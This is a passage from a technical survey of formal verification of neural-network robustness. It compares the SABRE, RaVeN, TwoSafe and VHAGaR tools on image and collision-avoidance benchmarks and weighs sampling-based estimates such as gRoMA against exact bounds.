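Fukuda and colleagues also follow the differences between two copies of the network, but their tool, SABRE, bounds the change in one output score and does not consider labels. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron and separately analyzes the case where the neuron's input is larger in the first copy and the case where it is larger in the second.

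Suppose this input differs by some amount d between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, the difference must lie between 0 and d. A single pair of linear bounds valid for the whole range allows any value from −0.5 to 0.5 when d = 0, even though the true difference is 0. If the tool treats positive and negative d separately, linear bounds describe the range from 0 to d exactly in each case, which removes the error at d = 0.

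The method is still incomplete, because the tool can run out of useful splits without reaching an answer. Even when the sign of every difference is known, the constraint "between 0 and d" allows combinations that the network cannot produce.

Fukuda and colleagues first ran RaVeN, an existing verifier that does not split, and then used SABRE on the problems it had left unsolved:

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Time limit |
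|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 7 minutes |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 10 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 30 to 120 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 30 to 120 minutes |

Together, the two tools solved 319 of the 817 problems (39%). Splitting differences worked better than the usual method of splitting individual neurons on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where the usual method solved up to 31 more problems. SABRE did worst there when the two inputs had to be very close together, but it did better than the usual method at the largest distance tested.

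The four image networks are larger than any that TwoSafe verified, but their verification problems are global only in a narrow sense. Both images in a pair must stay within 2/256 to 12/256 of a given seed image at every pixel, and they may differ from each other by at most 3/256 per pixel. The proof covers every such pair, but not images elsewhere in the input space.

### What bit flips would require

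None of the three two-copy tools has a setting for the number of changed inputs. TwoSafe and SABRE bound the change in each input separately, so on binary inputs they allow either no flips or any number of flips. VHAGaR supports L∞ changes and six kinds of image change. One of these, occlusion, blackens pixels at a fixed position, so on a black-and-white image it flips white pixels in a known region.

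Adding a Hamming bound to VHAGaR's program would be simple on paper. For each pair of bits xi and xi′, introduce a binary variable di with the constraints

xi − xi′ ≤ di, xi′ − xi ≤ di and d1 + … + dn ≤ k.

The program would be hard to solve. When only a known region can change, many first-layer neurons in a convolutional network have the same value in both copies. When any k bits may flip, this isn't guaranteed for any neuron that reads an input bit. The linear relaxation would also be weaker, because it would allow 2k bits to change by half instead of k bits to flip.

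SABRE works with linear constraints, so it could require the absolute differences between the two inputs to add up to at most k. For binary inputs, this sum equals the Hamming distance, so a proof would cover all combinations of up to k bit flips. However, a counterexample might contain fractional values, in which case it would not represent a real attack.

TwoSafe accepts a different bound for each input. With a small extension, it could leave a chosen set of bits free and hold the others equal in both copies. A covering would then reduce the number of proofs, as it does for single images. For two flips in a 784-bit input, 378 proofs would be enough, one for each pair of rows. But each proof would have to allow arbitrary changes to 56 bits of any confident input, a much larger change than any in TwoSafe's published results. The proofs might succeed only at confidence levels that few inputs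 reach.

### Estimates from samples

Sampling scales to much larger networks because it only requires running them. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) uses sampling to estimate how likely a random small change is to cause a confident mistake. For each label, it samples inputs with that label, samples small changes to each one, and averages the estimated failure rates. To estimate failures too rare to appear in the samples, it fits a normal distribution to the scores of the wrong labels. The estimate therefore depends on how well that distribution fits the rare, high scores that indicate failures.

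Even a perfect estimate of this probability would not rule out attacks. Suppose each sampled 784-bit image had exactly one pair of bits that changes the label when both are flipped. Flipping two random bits would then change the label only about 0.0003% of the time, but an attacker who searched all the pairs could change the label of every sampled image.

In experiments by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, sampling fell well short of finding the largest lead at which an attack still succeeds. Sampling can only give a lower bound on this lead, because it may miss a more confident input that is also vulnerable. For an MNIST network, VHAGaR determined the exact lead above which a 3 by 3 black square in the centre of the image cannot turn a "2" into a "3". The bounds from sampling were only about a third as high. Across all experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high as those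 from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from sampling random inputs.

Sampling is better suited to averages, including the average distance that Ruan and colleagues measure. If the distances had a standard deviation of one pixel across images, the average over 5,300 images would have a margin of error of about 0.03 pixels at 95% confidence. Adding more images would not correct errors in computing the individual distances.
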